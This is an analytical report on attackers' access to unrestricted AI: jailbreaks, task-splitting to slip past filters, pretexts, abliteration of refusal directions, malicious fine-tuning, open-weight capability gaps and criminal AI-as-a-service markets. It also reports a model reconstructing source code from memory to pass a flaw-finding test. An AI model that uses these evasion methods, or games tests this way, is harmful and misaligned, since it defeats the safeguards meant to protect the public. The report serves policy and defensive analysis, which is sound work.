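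To some extent, developers can wrongly block less defensive work without giving up the protection. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5, and that it resists the automated attacker about as well as Fable 5. Anthropic also stopped blocking searches for flaws in source code but still blocks them in compiled programs, because people without the source code are more likely to be attackers. That is a reasonable guess for commercial software, but attackers can also read the source code of open-source programs.

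Even a good filter wrongly flags many requests when most users are honest. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that caught 95% of jailbreaks on an old, small model while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, a service that gets a million honest requests a day would wrongly flag 50,000. Commercial filters may do much better, but their developers must still choose between missing more attacks and blocking more honest users.

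### Whether a jailbroken model is still as good

A jailbroken model may still give poor answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues named this loss of quality in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Instructions for a bomb are hard to grade, so the researchers made models refuse harmless subjects with known answers, such as mathematics. They then tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions and graded the answers. Every jailbreak got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, so a model jailbroken with the worst method got most of its answers wrong.

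That worst case no longer describes the best jailbreaks. On CyberGym, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6% without OpenAI's best jailbreak and 83.0% with it. This small loss fits the institute's experience with its own jailbreaks.

The CyberGym result applies to fewer cases than it seems to, however. Sol evidently did these tasks without a jailbreak when the filters weren't blocking them, so the jailbreak mainly had to hide the work from the filters. The jailbreaks in *The Jailbreak Tax* had to overcome more refusal by the model itself. OpenAI also measured the best jailbreak from an enormous search, and a criminal's would probably be cruder. So a jailbreak can leave a recent model's capability almost intact, but the average jailbreak may still reduce it a lot.

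Filters can also reduce capability by sending a flagged request to a weaker model, as when Fable 5 passes one to Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested how often its models could turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working exploits. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. If a jailbreak fails at the hard step, the attacker may therefore still get an answer, but from a model that is much worse at that step.

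Splitting a task can have a similar effect. The security firm Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests while trying to make it reproduce exploits for known flaws. In ten sessions, its testers got useful pieces by asking only for things that looked defensive or educational, without showing the model the target or telling it the goal. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one only with help from a weaker model, which supplied the crucial steps for turning the pieces into a working attack.

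Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results. If so, the testers got around Fable's safeguards but gained little from using the stronger model. Anthropic drew the same conclusion about the Amazon report. It tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity uses this reasoning. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If the first score is zero, the others don't count. For example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw from 2021, would score highly if nobody else knew of the flaw. Today it would score zero because every scanner can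 detect Log4Shell.

This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it is less useful for deciding whether attackers have a helpful-only model, because it ignores convenience. An attacker who can do everything in one conversation with a strong model saves time, even if weaker models could do each part. Anthropic also has an interest in finding that jailbreaks of its own products are minor, although in the Amazon case government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

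### Why long tasks are harder to judge

When someone asks for instructions to make nerve gas, a filter can identify the harm from that one request. A hacking job may involve hundreds of steps in which the model reads code, runs a program, sees an error and tries again. A programmer fixing the same software would take most of the same steps, so a filter that checks one step at a time often finds nothing to block.

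A long task also gives the filters more evidence. The testing firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past Fable 5's safeguards and failed. It found that the filters reacted to more than risky words and detected the overall pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. This is consistent with the institute's slower progress on long tasks with Fable 5.

But the pattern takes time to appear. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the test of exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns. By the time the safeguards block an attacker, the model may have explained how a flaw works, but it probably won't have produced a finished exploit.

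Attackers can also stop the pattern from forming by starting a new conversation for each piece, which Trajectory Labs did in its one success against Log4Shell. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra now make better use of information from several conversations. This should make it harder to split the work within one account, but it won't catch someone who spreads it over several accounts or companies.

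For these reasons, a success rate on single questions is a poor guide to how useful a jailbreak is in an attack. The failure of the 30 public jailbreaks on Fable 5 is good evidence about casual users, but weaker evidence about a patient group that asks for one innocent-looking component at a time. And a screenshot of one forbidden answer doesn't show that the user could get the model to work through a whole intrusion.

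### How long a jailbreak lasts

A developer can remove a jailbreak by retraining a filter, often without changing the model. OpenAI has a team for this and continues to search automatically for new jailbreaks after release. In June, Anthropic said it was setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the channels where people report the most important jailbreaks, and it invites researchers to submit them.

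Attackers can sometimes adapt a jailbreak after a fix instead of starting over. Trajectory Labs had found a way to make Opus 4.8 exploit a flaw in Firefox despite an early version of Fable 5's safeguards. When Anthropic changed the safeguards before launch, the testers needed five days to adapt their method. That is a serious delay in the middle of an attack, but a well-funded group planning months ahead could accept it. Anthropic expects its filters to hold for only several days against continuous attack by top experts.

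Secrecy helps the attacker more than skill does at this stage. Developers fix the jailbreaks they know about, and they learn quickly about any that spread on public forums. A jailbreak that a group keeps to itself could last much longer, but only that group benefits. So large numbers of criminals are unlikely to share a jailbreak that keeps working on the newest models for months, unless a developer is careless about fixing it.

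Developers can also detect attempts to find a jailbreak. The Star describes how the institute's team used an algorithm to send one chatbot thousands of prompts until it complied. The institute has permission to do this, but a criminal would be sending thousands of suspicious requests from an account that the developer can ban. For Astra, OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it judges to be higher risk, so the model may become harder to jailbreak as the attacker keeps trying. The attacker can open new accounts, as many attackers in Anthropic's reports did, but has to keep finding new identities and ways to pay.

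### Who gets close to a helpful-only model

How much a jailbreak recovers depends at least as much on the request as on the attacker. In 2025, an expert needed about ten minutes to get a model to answer a single harmful question outside biology and hacking. Someone less skilled might take longer or copy a known method, but it still isn't hard, and a model that answers such questions is close to helpful-only for that purpose. This is probably still true of many models and subjects, because the strict new filters cover only a few areas.

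The group is much smaller for hacking with the newest models. A skilled team with several days could probably get single questions answered, and sometimes much more. Under the institute's jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol complied on long tasks and kept nearly all of its capability. No published result comes closer to the developer's internal version. State hacking groups may have equally skilled people, but they would lack the institute's view of the filters.

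An ordinary criminal who relies on public jailbreaks is unlikely to get this far with a model like Fable 5.1. The same person could do much better with an Opus model from earlier in 2026, since the automated attacker succeeded on more than half its tasks with Opus 4.7 and 4.8. That attacker used a helpful-only model to plan its moves, which a criminal wouldn't have, but the groups in Anthropic's September report got enough help by using pretexts and splitting up tasks.

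Jailbreaks recover the least in biology. Developers have protected it the longest, and testers have needed hours to break those protections even with expert methods. A person who wants a weapon also needs repeated help with laboratory problems, so a novice who got one forbidden answer about a virus would still lack most of the help an expert assistant could give.

Even for a capable group, a jailbreak is often not worth the time and risk. GTG-1002 got most of its work done by telling Claude that it was doing defensive testing. The group could have spent days looking for a jailbreak instead, at some risk of losing its accounts.

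## How close open-weight models without safeguards come to the frontier

The fixes and bans that limit a jailbreak don't affect someone who has downloaded a model. Z.ai can't update a copy of GLM-5.2 on someone else's server, see how it is used, or take it back. If the user has also removed the model's refusals, it will attempt nearly anything. Such a model therefore passes the compliance and lasting-access tests almost by definition, and the dispute is about its capability. That depends on how good the best downloadable models are and how much removing their refusals damages them.

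### Why refusals come off

Safety training seems mostly to teach a model when to withhold an ability, without removing the ability. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews several studies that suggest this. ("Abliteration" means editing refusals out of a model's weights.) In one study, a common kind of safety training taught a model to bypass its capacity for toxic text but left that capacity in place. Another found that the weights most important to safety make up about 3% of the total and are largely separate from those that make the model useful. Someone who wants to undo the training therefore has fairly few weights to target.

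The older way to remove a model's safeguards is to train it further on examples that teach it to comply instead of refuse. In 2023, researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with ten harmful examples and a few dollars of fine-tuning. Others cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model to about 1% for less than $200.

The newer way edits the weights directly. While a model reads a request, its internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. In 2024, as Young recounts, Arditi and colleagues took the average position for harmful requests in each of 13 chat models and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gave a direction in that space. Adding this direction to a model's activity made it refuse harmless requests, while removing it mostly stopped the model from refusing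 harmful ones and left most of its other behaviour unchanged.

Some later studies found that several directions in a model's activations affect refusal. In one model with 8 billion parameters, a single direction had most of the effect, and smaller ones, including one for role-play, adjusted it. Other studies found that models represent "this request is harmful" separately from "refuse this request", so a model whose refusals have been removed may still recognise the harm in what it is helping with.

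Stripping should be getting harder if newer safety training spreads refusal more widely through a model. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer open-weight models, using the same methods and the same amount of searching on each, and had a separate AI model grade the edited models' answers to 972 harmful prompts. With methods based on directions, the newer models kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more of their refusals than the older ones. With a method that doesn't look for a direction, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. Some newer models resist stripping better, but the results vary by model and method and show no consistent trend.

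Young's largest models had about 32 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places in the 3-trillion-parameter class, is roughly a hundred times bigger. Young also stopped each search after a fixed number of tries, which an attacker wouldn't have to do.

### What stripping costs the model

The best evidence about a large, recent model comes from Anthropic. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe removing the safeguards from a copy of GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published around the end of August. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the main figures. The removal took about 2,200 processor-hours and cost roughly $4,400. It reduced the model's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, without lowering its scores on science questions.

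This is a much smaller loss than the worst jailbreaks cause, and a model without safeguards is also more convenient, because the user can ask for things plainly. But science questions test hacking ability only indirectly. An intrusion can take hundreds of steps, and a slight loss of reliability at each one could add up without showing in the answers to science questions.

A clumsier edit can do more damage. Young found that a standard quick check, which measures how far the edit changes the first word of a model's answers, did not limit the loss of ability. Counting phrases such as "I can't help" can also miss refusals. In one practitioner's comparison, a phrase count found 3 to 5 refusals per hundred prompts where an AI judge found more than 33. Some of those models apparently no longer sounded like they were refusing but still did not help. So a person who downloads an "uncensored" model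 could easily get one that is worse than the original without knowing it.

Removing a model's safeguards also doesn't make it much more capable. In a study that Young cites, an edit raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, while its score on security tasks rose from 46% to 50%. Another study found that models with their safeguards removed made more optimistic decisions, even on a task where the original models had refused nothing. Anthropic suspected that its own helpful-only snapshot had the same fault.

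### How often the unmodified models refuse

For much hacking work, an attacker doesn't need to remove a model's safeguards first. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, gave GLM-5.2 thirty requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Public jailbreaks didn't help much and tended to make its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI had it develop an exploit step by step.

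Other testers report much the same:

- A joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated network.
- DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, occasionally refused, mainly when the task was to take a program apart. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, says that asking again a few times was enough.
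- GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 simulated attacks set by the security laboratory Irregular, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

These models refuse when a user states a malicious purpose, but Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 show that the refusals are easy to get past. The model refused when Fasano and colleagues asked it outright to attack a critical system in a simulated world, but it complied in 64% of 50 attempts when they said the attack was an authorised exercise. A second method, which works only for someone who controls how the model runs, succeeded 92% of the time, and a version with its safeguards removed complied every time. The cover story failed against Claude with its safeguards on. It had worked for GTG-1002 a year earlier, so the failure probably reflects newer safeguards more than a permanent difference between closed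 and open models.

Removing safeguards therefore matters most for requests that are obviously harmful, and perhaps for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. A version without safeguards would presumably refuse very few such questions. For hacking, the main benefit is that attackers no longer have to pretend that a client authorised the work.

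This also makes the published hacking scores useful for estimating what stripped models can do, although CAISI didn't test any. If GLM-5.2 already attempts every exploit task, its score reflects its ability, and stripping its safeguards wouldn't raise the score much.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

An attacker with the weights could also train the model to be better at causing harm. Before OpenAI released its open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, it tried to find out how much more dangerous this training would make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method "malicious fine-tuning".

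The researchers built two harmful versions of the model. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a threat and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag problems in an environment where it could write and run code. They then compared both versions with closed models and other open-weight models.

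The harmful versions of gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High level for both kinds of risk. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it didn't advance the frontier much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

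OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had a reason to welcome this result. But the test was well designed. One of the best training operations in the world acted as the attacker, so few real attackers could have got more out of the same model.

The finding is about gpt-oss, though, which was some way behind the frontier. On two hacking benchmarks, CAISI scored it at 42.2% and 49.5%, against 65.6% and 73.5% for GPT-5. Even expert malicious training won't make a weak enough model dangerous, but the same training could make a stronger one dangerous.

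Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 is the closest later test, but Fasano and colleagues made the model more willing without making it more skilled. Z.ai had already done some work on the model's skill before the release, when it tried to distil hacking ability from leading American models. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance in its July tests, and it thinks the scores are probably slightly too low. The worst case for a late-2026 model is likely to be somewhat above the published scores, but it is hard to say by how much.

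### The gap in months

Testers usually express the gap as a delay. They take the best open-weight model, find the closed model that performed about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

AISI tests the models in two ways. Short tasks, from novice to expert level, test particular skills such as finding a flaw in a website or reverse-engineering a program. "Cyber ranges" are simulated networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives newer results for the ranges. The research group Epoch AI combines many hacking benchmarks into one index, which Barry uses in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

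| Source | Open-weight model | Delay in hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months on short tasks, over 7 on the main range |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, just under 7 on the main range |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI in September 2026, according to Vonk | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
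| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4–5 months on three new ranges |

The last delay runs from Claude Mythos 5 in June to Kimi K3.1 Pro's launch in October and the release of its weights in November.

The estimates for GLM-5.3 differ because the testers use different benchmarks and combine the scores differently. The evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI thinks the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 and has stayed roughly the same since.

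A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in ability, because progress at the frontier has been uneven. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026, were some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models from before that jump. AISI warned that this result didn't show whether open-weight developers could make the same jump.

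By autumn, Kimi K3.1 Pro had become the first open-weight model to perform about as well as Mythos 5 on ranges with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones, though neither model completed the hardest range. Mythos 5 was at the frontier in June, and Anthropic had offered it only to organisations it had vetted.

It isn't clear whether open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in hacking than in other abilities. Epoch AI finds that they have trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026, which is less than its figure for hacking. But CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, while AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks.

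### The gap in scores

AISI's main cyber range simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. In July, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times.

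The range has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing it shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network once it has initial access. AISI also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

The gap was wider in exploit writing. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress towards a full exploit, UK AISI / CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24% and Kimi K3 at 32%. At the final stage, the attacker can run any code on the target. But Kimi K3 reached that stage for none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models reached it for 20 on average.

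GLM-5.3 reached it about a month later. In Anthropic's version of the test, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On 100 tasks based on other open-source programs, it took full control in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero. Anthropic also let a researcher use GLM-5.3 for a day to look for flaws in a popular browser. With less than an hour of the researcher's attention, the model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

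GLM-5.3 looks much worse in CAISI's results. It scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best American result was 100%, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, where the best was 44.4%. Part of the difference comes from scoring, since CAISI gives partial credit and takes the best of three tries. But CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American result available, while Anthropic compared it with a model that was already five months old, so GLM-5.3 can be almost level with the best model from April and still be far behind the best from September.

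Vonk points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that a cheap open-weight rival is dangerous. CAISI's comparison is the better guide to how far GLM-5.3 is from the frontier, but Anthropic's may still be the better guide to how worried to be. In April, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, and a model's ability to break into a browser doesn't decline when a newer model is better at it.

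Some of GLM-5.3's skill may not carry over to real targets. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory. It could presumably find a planted flaw by comparing the program with the version it remembered. This wouldn't work on a real, undiscovered flaw, which is in the remembered version too. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so this casts more doubt on the scores themselves than on the gap between open and closed models.

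In all of these comparisons, the closed models' external filters were switched off. People who haven't passed a check can't switch them off, and the newest public models refuse or block most exploit writing. For someone without approved access, a downloaded model may well be the best available help with writing exploits, even though it is months behind the frontier.

### Money, hardware and skill

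GLM-5.3's weights come in 141 files and need data-centre hardware to run. Even CAISI, which has a government's resources, rented cloud servers to run GLM-5.2.

The running costs are low once the hardware is available. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a cyber range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. In another of Anthropic's sessions, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known flaw in Chrome into a working chain of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. The session would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

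Low prices partly make up for low success rates. An attacker who writes exploits on a private copy of the target software can fail seven times out of eight and keep trying, because no defender sees the failures. Inside a victim's network, each failure might set off an alarm, so a stronger model would be much more useful there.

But someone who pays Z.ai's prices uses Z.ai's servers, where the company can monitor requests and close accounts. The lasting-access test is therefore a little harder to pass than it first appears, because someone who has the weights permanently may still lose access to the computers that run them.

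Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill, but attackers may not need that skill themselves. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could have removed GLM-5.3's safeguards for about $1,200, and other people posted modified versions within days of its release. An attacker who can't run such a model can look for a criminal service that does.

Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it, though a privately run model would leave few traces.

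### Training models to resist stripping

Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that the company screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trains it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training still protects a downloaded copy. Anthropic says that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards". That is harsh, since the model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, but removing the safeguards cost only a few thousand dollars.

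Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. Young reviews several attempts:

| Defence | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Train the model while attacking its refusal direction | Attacks succeeded 10% of the time instead of 53% |
| Teach longer refusals, which spread the signal over many words | Refusals fell by at most 10%, against 70–80% without the defence |
| Remove the direction at random during training, so that the model learns to rebuild its refusals | Attack success fell by about 95% |
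| Add decoy directions that mislead the attacker's search | Attacks succeeded 18% of the time instead of 88.7% |
| Defences designed against further harmful training, tested against a direct edit to the weights | Attacks still succeeded 79–98% of the time, against 99% with no defence |

The first four results are impressive, but each defence was tested against the kind of attack it was built for. The last row shows what can happen when the attacker tries a different kind. Several of these tests used models with only 8 billion parameters, and another study in Young's review found that small changes to an attack can reverse a claim that a defence is durable. The developer can't change the defence after release, and attackers then have as long as they like to find a way around it.

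Developers can instead let attackers remove the refusals but train the model to answer most hazardous requests with convincing falsehoods. If this worked reliably, a stripped model would pass the compliance test but fail the capability test, and the attacker might not find out until something went wrong. This defence should work better for a chemical recipe than for an exploit, because an attacker can test an exploit in seconds.

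Developers can also leave a dangerous skill out of a model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it. Removing safeguards can't restore a skill that the model doesn't have, although more training might. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges even with the curbs, and perhaps it would have done better without them. It is difficult to remove hacking ability from a model while making it much better at programming, because the two skills overlap heavily.

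### Defenders can download them too

Anyone who defends a network can use the same files, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 when it was broken into. Defenders can adapt the model to their work and rely on it not to change or disappear. They can also remove its safeguards, if their employer allows it. Z.ai justifies releasing GLM-5.3 partly by arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools without depending on a few closed companies. Cisco has released open-weight models, called Antares, that look for vulnerabilities in code.

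People disagree about whether this helps defenders as much as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue's view that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted there, calls this overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week and defenders such as hospitals can't. Delangue is right that one patch can protect every computer that installs it, but an attacker with the same model needs to find only one organisation that hasn't installed it.

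Defenders with verified access to closed models have an advantage because those models are stronger than any that can be downloaded. The delay of four to seven months is also a rough estimate of how long OpenAI's "defender's window" lasts. In that time, defenders can use a model like Mythos 5.2 to find a great many flaws, and a well-run software company can fix them, but a hospital with old equipment may need years to do so.

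## What criminals get when they buy AI access

A criminal who can't run a stripped model can buy AI access instead. Since 2023, sellers on underground forums have advertised "uncensored" chatbots that will supposedly write anything. Other sellers offer cheap or stolen access to production models, such as Claude and Gemini, with their refusals intact.

Purchases are some evidence of what buyers can't already get. If attackers could easily get something like a frontier helpful-only model, few of them would need to buy or steal a guarded one.

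### The "uncensored" chatbots of 2023

WormGPT, the first of these services to become famous, went on sale on the website Hack Forums in June 2023. Enterprise Security Tech reports that it ran on GPT-J, a free open-source model, and that prices ranged from €60 for a month's access to €5,000 for a private copy. It closed in August, after the journalist Brian Krebs named its developer. By then, FraudGPT and many imitators were also on sale.

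*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) investigated what these sellers were really offering. The title is the researchers' name for a malicious application built on a language model. They searched 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums and found 14 such services. They obtained nine of them, seven by buying access and two as free samples.

The researchers also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, and never received access. Other customers reported similar experiences with WormGPT, and some called FraudGPT a scam. The seller of another service, DarkBERT, became suspicious when the researchers asked how well it worked, and refused to sell. So a criminal who tried to buy the best-known "unrestricted" models in 2023 could easily have received nothing.

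People still paid for WormGPT. The researchers traced 84 payments, worth $28,325, that its cryptocurrency addresses received between 20 July and 12 September 2023. WormGPT closed in August, so some of the later customers may have paid for a product that no longer existed.

Most of the services that did work were OpenAI's models under another name. Lin and colleagues identified the models from the services' code, web pages and network traffic, and trained a program to recognise the style of each model where those clues weren't enough. They then sent every service the same set of malicious requests. The results for code were:

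| Service | Price | Model behind it | Replies that contained code | Replies with code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 78% | 67% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 35% | 22% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 14% | 5% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 | 100% | 65% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 100% | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 89% | 52% |
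| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | An "uncensored" Llama 2 | 90% | 21% |

EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all ran on GPT-3.5, yet EscapeGPT produced usable code more than ten times as often as XXXGPT. Most of this gap arose because XXXGPT rarely produced any code at all, rather than from a difference in coding skill. Presumably its jailbreak was poor, so GPT-3.5 still refused most requests from customers who paid $90 a month to avoid refusals.

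FreedomGPT, which ran on a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2, had the opposite fault. It nearly always supplied code, but only about a fifth of its replies contained code that would compile.

DarkGPT, Evil-GPT and WolfGPT did fairly well on both. They used older OpenAI models, which Lin and colleagues class as uncensored because, unlike GPT-3.5, they would produce harmful content without a jailbreak. These were the closest thing to a helpful-only model on the criminal market, but all three services stopped working after OpenAI retired the models on 4 January 2024.

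Even the code that compiled often didn't do what the customer wanted. When the researchers asked for exploits for two known flaws in a piece of call-centre software, they got 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Most of those 22 only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. The services' phishing emails were poor too. In a test, 83 people recognised 78% of them, compared with 69% of real phishing emails from before GPT-3.5.

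Much of this was also available for free. The researchers found 198 public chatbots with similar aims on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can set up a bot on an existing model. The bots were popular but unreliable, and they refused about half of requests to build a phishing site on ethical grounds.

All these figures come from models that are now badly out of date. They show that buyers in 2023 got poor value, but a similar service built on a 2026 model could do far more.

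### Xanthorox and the new WormGPTs

After WormGPT closed, other sellers took over its name. In 2025, the security company Cato Networks got into two of the new versions and found that each ran on an existing model. Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models* identifies the two versions as keanu-WormGPT, which ran on xAI's Grok, and xzin0vich-WormGPT, which ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Customers paid for access to a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. The sellers had rewritten the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to a model before the user's message, and may have trained the models further.

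CyberScoop reports that services sold as WormGPT are usually assembled from open-source models and other tools. How secure a buyer's access is depends partly on which model the seller uses. xAI could end keanu-WormGPT by closing the accounts behind it, but no developer could take Mixtral away from a seller, because its weights are public. The buyer would still depend on the seller, who could disappear at any time.

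The sellers of Xanthorox made bolder claims, advertising a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could write malware, ransomware and phishing messages by itself. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, which its makers had connected using open-source software. Google closed all the accounts and projects it could link to the service.

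Customers who chose Xanthorox for its privacy were therefore sending at least some of their requests to Google. Google concludes from this and similar cases that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on established ones instead. That conclusion is fair for Xanthorox, because its sellers had good reason to use their own model if they had one.

Xanthorox was still on the market in June, when Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) surveyed what was for sale. Rapid7, a security company, found that most products were jailbroken commercial models, altered open-weight models or new interfaces for either:

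- FraudGPT had become a simple wrapper around jailbroken commercial models. Its customers used it less for advanced malware than for running a fraud from start to finish, including the fake website, the messages and the scripts for talking to victims.
- Various products called WormGPT shared no code with the original. Many were wrappers around Grok or Mixtral.
- GhostGPT, a Telegram bot, sold itself on convenience and uncensored answers, but there was little independent evidence of what it could do.
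- KawaiiGPT was free or nearly free and seemed to offer only basic functions.

Sellers were also reusing names from the 2023 study, such as DarkGPT and WolfGPT, although the original services had stopped working. Rapid7 thinks many of these services are short-lived scams but that some do remove restrictions. It also found professional systems costing thousands of dollars. The extra money pays for features such as a reliable operator and connections to other criminal tools, so a higher price doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

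Rapid7 didn't measure quality the way Lin and colleagues had, and its survey came out more than two months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. A seller running a copy of that model with its refusals removed could offer something much closer to what WormGPT's advertisements promised. So the poor record of earlier services is weak evidence of how good the best service a criminal could buy in December 2026 was.

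### The market in ordinary access

People can buy access to Claude or Gemini from a reseller without giving the developer a real name or paying full price. The reseller may provide a login or an API key, a code that lets software use a model at the key owner's expense. Some resellers pool many accounts and spread their customers' requests among them, so losing one account doesn't interrupt the service.

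Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, found discounts of 70% to 90% on AI subscriptions in the summer of 2026. One reseller, Poison Claude, charged 5% to 15% of the official price for each token (a small piece of text). It said it could charge so little because promotional credits covered most of its costs. A mistake in its setup revealed that it had 881 users. According to Gizmodo, sellers in this market offer round-the-clock support and money-back guarantees.

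Poison Claude offered three Opus models and one Sonnet model, but not Fable. The American government had blocked Fable 5's distribution for part of June, so the seller may not have been able to get it. Fable's absence therefore doesn't show that customers were avoiding its stricter filters.

Demand seems to be growing. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that underground demand for Gemini and Claude accounts and for coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin rose sharply in 2026. Average prices more than doubled during the year. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Infosecurity Magazine) adds that TeamPCP, a criminal group that plants malicious code in open-source software, collects logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

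State-linked groups also want this kind of access. In May, Google described a Chinese group, UNC5673, that mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia and uses software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another group, UNC6201, tried to use a program that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Google thinks such groups want to use the best models heavily and anonymously, without paying full price or losing all their access to a ban.

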